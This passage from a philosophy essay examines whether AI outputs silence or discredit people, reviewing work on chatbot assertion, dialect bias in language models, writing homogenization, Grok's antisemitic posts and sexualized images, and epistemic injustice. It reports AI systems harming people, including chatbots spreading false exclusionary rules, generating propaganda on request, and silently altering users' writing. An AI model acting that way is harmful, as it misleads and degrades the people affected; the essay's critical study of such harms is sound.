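Langton argued that what pornographers do with their words limits what women can do with theirs. Her argument was about speakers, and it is disputed whether a chatbot is one. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue that philosophers should take seriously the idea that current chatbots make assertions, but they also find the objections weighty.

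Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts from the idea that speakers take on commitments to the people they address. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you are responsible to that friend in particular for whether it's true. A home assistant might give its user in Amsterdam the starting time of a movie in Hong Kong and, when he complains, output a promise to be more careful. He is entitled to complain, but it's unclear who owed him the truth or who has to keep the promise. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

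Several philosophers fill the gap by holding the chatbot's owner responsible. Löhr replies that users can't make sense of the conversation unless they attribute the promise to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots don't really speak, in which case people have no words for what happens when one "answers" or "promises", or they do, in which case people need a broader notion of responsibility that can apply to a machine. Löhr prefers the second.

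The first option may have fewer drawbacks than Löhr thinks. People say that a clock tells them the time, but they don't think it owes them anything. Unlike a clock, though, a chatbot can respond to a complaint with a fluent apology, which makes it harder to remember that nobody has apologized.

Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots produce communication without being full participants in it, which is a reason to deny that they are communicative agents. The argument uses Jürgen Habermas's theory that people who communicate claim to be truthful about the world, to act appropriately toward others, and to be sincere. Those claims depend on the speaker's relations to the world, to other people and to their own inner life, and Monti argues that chatbots lack all three. A chatbot that showed which training texts lay behind an answer would come closer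 to giving reasons, but it would still lack those relations.

This dispute affects whom Marta can blame more than whether she has been silenced. If a station board shows the wrong platform, passengers miss their train even though nobody lied to them. Similarly, a false answer about the clamp can displace Marta's warning even if the answer doesn't count as an assertion.

### Silencing without a speaker

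An AI system's output can gain force from the institution that publishes it. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, imagines an immigrant named Immanuel who asks a city's chatbot about housing in the center. Contrary to city policy, it replies that immigrants shouldn't be allowed to live there because they bring crime. The reply doesn't change the policy, so an application from Immanuel would still be valid. But if he believes the reply and never applies, the false rule excludes him as effectively as a real one would. If clerks also take the reply for city policy and reject his form, his case becomes much like Langton's disablement by rule, because the form no longer counts as an application.

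The city would then be responsible for what its clerks did. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* makes the related argument that AI companies are morally responsible when the use of their chatbots leads to harm, even if they can't control every output, because they keep some control over the chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them.

Users' trust can have a similar effect without any official backing. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024), an algorithm contributes to testimonial injustice when people give it too much credibility and so believe it over the person it contradicts. The foreman may find the chatbot's confident answer more convincing than Marta's, even though she has seen the clamp and the chatbot has no access to it.

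Machine-written posts might also silence someone through sheer volume. If the building company fills a discussion of the site with hundreds of such posts praising its safety record, Marta's post stays up but few people find it. This has the same effect as demotion, although the platform hasn't penalized her. On Spewak's account, the company silences her only if it deprives her of influence illegitimately, and posing as a hundred people seems a clear case of that. A hundred coworkers who honestly thought the site was safe could also bury her post, but their numbers alone wouldn't make that silencing.

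### A preference for standard English

Users may be more exposed to a model's influence than anyone else, because its words can end up in their writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets in African American English, each paired with a machine translation into standard English. The researchers split each version into an opening and an ending, then asked the models which ending fit better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes," five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

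The table shows how often each model chose the ending in the same dialect as the opening, across 2,000 test pairs. The last column shows this rate after the researchers adjusted the models.

| Model | Standard English opening | African American English opening | African American English opening, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.1% | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 79.7% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
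| Mistral Small 3.1 | 88.6% | 29.5% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 75.5% | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.9% | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.6% | 41.3% | 65.4% |

In a separate test on the main dataset, Gemma chose the dialect ending 63.4% of the time, compared with 42.9% here. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, but a gap that large is a reason to give little weight to any one model's result. The general preference for standard English is better supported.

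The title claims more than the experiment tested. The models chose between two endings and didn't rewrite anyone's text. The preference would become a correction if a company used such a model to complete or edit people's sentences. In earlier research that the paper cites, Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect.

To adjust a model, the researchers calculated the average difference between its internal activity after openings in the dialect and after openings in standard English. They then added part of that difference to four of the model's layers as it ran, without retraining it. Three native speakers compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which model had produced them. They chose the adjusted model's continuation as the better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original model's 9.8%. All three were on the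 research team, so outsiders need to check the result.

Correction of this kind rarely stops a person from saying what she means. Both versions of the sentence about the room, for example, announce the same plan. But she loses her own way of speaking, which matters more in a song or a witness statement than in a note to a landlord. She can reject the changes if the tool shows them to her. Otherwise, she is in the same position as the student whose assistant toned down her flyer without telling her.

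### Lower ratings for the same message

A model can also judge a person by her words without changing them. Linguists study such judgments by playing recordings of the same message in two dialects and asking listeners to describe the speakers. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models by giving them matching texts in African American English and standard English. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty", even though no prompt mentioned race. According to the summary in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), neither larger models nor training on human feedback fixed the problem.

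Kondapally and colleagues tested whether the bias grows when a model is given the dialect and standard English versions of a text together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a standard English version written by a crowdworker. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated every text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

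Even when the models rated the tweets separately, the standard English versions generally scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. Kondapally and colleagues measured each gap as an effect size, which is the average difference in ratings divided by how much that difference varied between pairs. The effect size for how articulate a tweet was fell between 0.59 and 0.69, where by convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

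Side-by-side comparison increased DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes by an average of 52% and raised the number of traits with at least a medium effect from 8 to 11. The other two models also showed wider gaps on most traits, but some other versions of Llama had smaller side-by-side gaps than the version in the main test.

Telling DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini which tweet was in which dialect made the side-by-side gaps even wider. Sap and colleagues had found the opposite with people, who rated tweets in the dialect as less offensive once they knew the dialect. A company therefore shouldn't assume a label that helps human annotators will also help a model.

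Some of the gap may come from formality. A crowdworker who rewrites a casual tweet in standard English may also tidy it up, and a tidier text could seem more articulate in any dialect. Testing a third version in casual standard English would separate the effect of dialect from that of formality. Formality is a less convincing explanation for differences in rated intelligence or laziness, since a tidy tweet isn't evidence that its author works hard.

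These ratings don't silence anyone until someone uses them. If an employer ranks cover letters with such a model, applicants who write in the dialect may lose credibility with a manager who never reads their letters. That would closely resemble testimonial injustice, except that the prejudice would operate through software the manager may believe is neutral.

### Faster essays that sound more American

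A model can push people toward Western writing styles as well as standard English. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks off. They randomly assigned some participants to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

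With AI suggestions, Indian participants' average time per text fell by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180. Americans' average fell by 30%, from 232 seconds to 161. Americans gained more per accepted suggestion but not overall, a distinction missing from the paper's abstract, which says only that they gained more. Indians accepted more suggestions, and AI supplied about 53% of their final text, compared with 42% for Americans.

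The suggestions also made Indian and American texts more alike. Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found that the average similarity between the two countries' texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, so the suggestions partly made everyone's writing more uniform. But Indian writing moved further toward unassisted American writing than American writing did toward unassisted Indian writing, though both shifts were small.

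The reported p-values probably make these results look too certain. Each text appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of comparisons aren't independent.

In another test, a simple program correctly identified whether a writer was Indian or American 90.6% of the time without AI suggestions and 83.5% of the time with them. For the email to the boss, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Writers had little reason to mention food or festivals in that email, so the program had probably been relying on differences in style.

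It's less clear that Indian writers changed what they wrote about. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Three texts by Indians who received suggestions named sushi as a favorite food, and none by Indians who didn't receive them did. But the share who chose Christmas barely differed, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that descriptions of the Hindu festival of Diwali lost cultural detail when participants wrote with AI suggestions. In one example, a participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one with suggestions wrote about "happiness and warmth". But the second text still mentions oil lamps and fireworks, and a different person wrote it, so some of the difference may come from the writers rather than the suggestions.

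These writers didn't have to accept the suggestions, and they ignored about 88% of them. For people who find English slow or tiring to write, saving a minute and a half may determine whether they finish a text. The same tool could therefore help people speak and make them sound less like themselves. Suggestions based on a writer's earlier work might preserve more of her style, but the experiment didn't test that.

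### Abuse made with Grok

AI output can also harm people who didn't ask for it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages publicly on the social network X, and in early 2026 people used it to make sexualized images of real women.

Responsibility for the images is relatively clear, because users chose the women and asked for the pictures, and xAI supplied the tool. The antisemitic posts are closer to Löhr's gap because a model generated the wording, but the company that builds and runs a chatbot is still the obvious party to answer for its posts. Mollema also discusses Grok's 2025 remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk had at times endorsed. That overlap makes it harder to treat a chatbot's output as unconnected to its owner, though it doesn't prove that Musk caused the remarks.

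The images wrong the women in them whether or not those women are silenced. Kay and colleagues describe people using faked pornography to harass, blackmail and degrade others, and cite a 2023 report that pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online. A woman who responds by speaking out more than before has still suffered a serious violation, so a ban on these images can be justified without showing that they silence women.

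The images would also silence her if they made her hold back or made others stop taking her seriously, and both are plausible. If strangers can turn any photo of her into pornography, she may stop posting photos or leave the site, which would be a form of smothering. If a fake nude appears under a politician's speech, some viewers may treat her as a joke, much as sellers treated *Ordeal* as more pornography.

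The images show the abuse, but not that the targeted women then withdrew from public speech. Researchers could test this by comparing how much these women posted before and after the abuse with how much similar, untargeted women posted over the same periods. The comparison would have to include women who closed their accounts. To test separately whether the images affect a woman's credibility, researchers could show people the same speech with and without evidence that such an image exists, but not the image itself.

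Some participants in the study by Wang and colleagues saw a platform's bot as representing the community's norms. If Jewish users see Grok that way, an antisemitic post from it may discourage them more than the same words from a stranger, because it suggests that the company shares or tolerates the view. Jewish users may also dismiss the post as a malfunction, or post more in protest. A count of the antisemitic posts can't show which reaction was most common.

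### Four ways to wrong people as knowers

Kay and colleagues offer a wider account of such harms. They build on Fricker's distinction between testimonial injustice and hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks a concept for it. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, women had trouble saying what was wrong with the way men treated them at work. Kay and colleagues divide the harms of generative AI into four types:

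| Type | What happens | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats claims from its training data that discredit a group | ChatGPT complied with a request for propaganda denying the abuse of Uyghurs in China |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People deliberately use a model to discredit someone | A guide on the forum 4chan explained how to make white supremacist images with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator |
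| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents a group because it lacks cultural understanding | Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors broad American smiles |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | Some people get worse information because of their identity or language | GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Kurdish |

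The examples are better evidence of what models can produce than of what happens to people afterwards. The Uyghur text came from a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked for 100 false stories and got 80 from GPT-3.5 and all 100 from GPT-4. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test simulated misinformation and wasn't an authentic case of injustice. Bellingcat investigators reproduced the abuse of Bing Image Creator, which shows that its safety filters had failed, but not that viewers then trusted the targeted groups less.

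The airstrike example is stronger because people can get different figures just by asking in their own language. The discrepancy doesn't show which figure was right, though, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

AI can also discredit a speaker without producing anything. Kay and colleagues describe a candidate for the US Congress who falsely claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. Because convincing fakes exist, people can dismiss genuine evidence more easily. If Marta photographed the clamp, the foreman could say AI had made the picture. She would then have to prove the picture was real before anyone considered what it showed. Anyone could face this burden, but it is heaviest for people whose word others already doubt.

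### Concepts that a chatbot leaves out

Mollema adds a fifth type, "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which a culture gradually loses its concepts as people rely on models that omit those concepts. The main example is the Akan people of Ghana, whose concepts include *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *sunsum*, an unperceived principle that activates a person. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, such as "What gives life to the body?" None of the answers used an Akan concept.

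ChatGPT could probably have defined these words if asked, but Mollema argues that it doesn't use them to explain anything by default. As more Ghanaians take their questions to chatbots, they may therefore see their own ways of understanding life less often. Monti similarly worries that chatbots gradually reshape the language in which people understand their needs and wants.

Mollema calls the Akan example hypothetical, and it is weak evidence of erasure. The published questions are in English and don't mention Ghana, and an English encyclopedia would probably leave out *okra* too. A fairer test would ask the questions in an Akan language or say that the user is Akan. Even if the answers still left out the concepts, that would show only an omission. To show erasure, researchers would have to find that people who relied on chatbots came to use or understand the concepts less than similar people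 who didn't.

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues comes closer because it measured changes in people's writing. But it lasted only four short tasks, and an Indian writer who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali still knows how to celebrate it. Such small changes might affect what children learn about the festival if repeated over years, but one session can't show that.

### Does the injustice occur?

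In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) demands better evidence for claims of this kind about AI in health care. Critics worry that doctors will believe software over patients. Hummel accepts that this may happen but argues that it isn't automatically an epistemic injustice. It is one only if the patient knows something relevant and gets less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice or another feature that makes the treatment unjust. A pilot, for example, doesn't wrong airline passengers by ignoring their advice on how to fly, even though they care a great deal about a safe flight.

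Marta has relevant knowledge because she saw the clamp. Whether the foreman wrongs her in Fricker's sense depends on why he believed the chatbot. If he would have taken its word over anyone's, he shows automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, which is dangerous on a scaffold but isn't prejudice against immigrants. If he would have believed a native-born carpenter over the chatbot, his prejudice played a part.

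Hummel does accept one case as proven, that of NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. American clinicians often have little choice but to use it. In one study, patients it had wrongly flagged as high risk were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Hummel concludes that the software discredits people who know more about their condition than its score reflects.

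This case seems to meet a lower standard than Hummel set earlier. It shows that the scores were inaccurate and that the errors affected some patients more than others, but not that anyone was prejudiced. The lower standard is more useful for AI, because software can disadvantage a group even when no one is hostile to it.

By that standard, the dialect ratings are a promising start. If two tweets mean the same thing and a model rates one writer as less intelligent, at least one rating is probably wrong, and the errors mostly disadvantage speakers of one dialect. But we still need evidence that someone lost credibility in a real decision because of such a rating. Most of the examples from Kay and colleagues have a similar gap. Mollema's argument has the largest gap, because even its evidence of what the model says comes from only four questions.

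Hummel also asks critics to show that an injustice, if it occurs, makes the system undesirable overall. In medicine, a tool might sometimes discount what patients know and still improve their care enough to be worth using. The writing experiment involves a milder trade-off, between saved time and lost style. Writers can often make this choice themselves, by accepting suggestions for the email to the boss and turning them off for the essay about Diwali. The women in the Grok images had no such choice and got nothing in return for the harm.

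Hummel admits that it can be unjust to demand evidence and accept only the kinds that experts already recognize. People with fibromyalgia have persistent pain that standard tests don't detect, so a doctor who trusted only test results would dismiss them. The same caution applies to claims of erasure. An Akan grandmother who says that her grandchildren no longer talk about *okra* has given evidence of a loss, even if no researcher has measured it. It would take more evidence to show that a chatbot caused the loss, rather than school, television or a move to the city.
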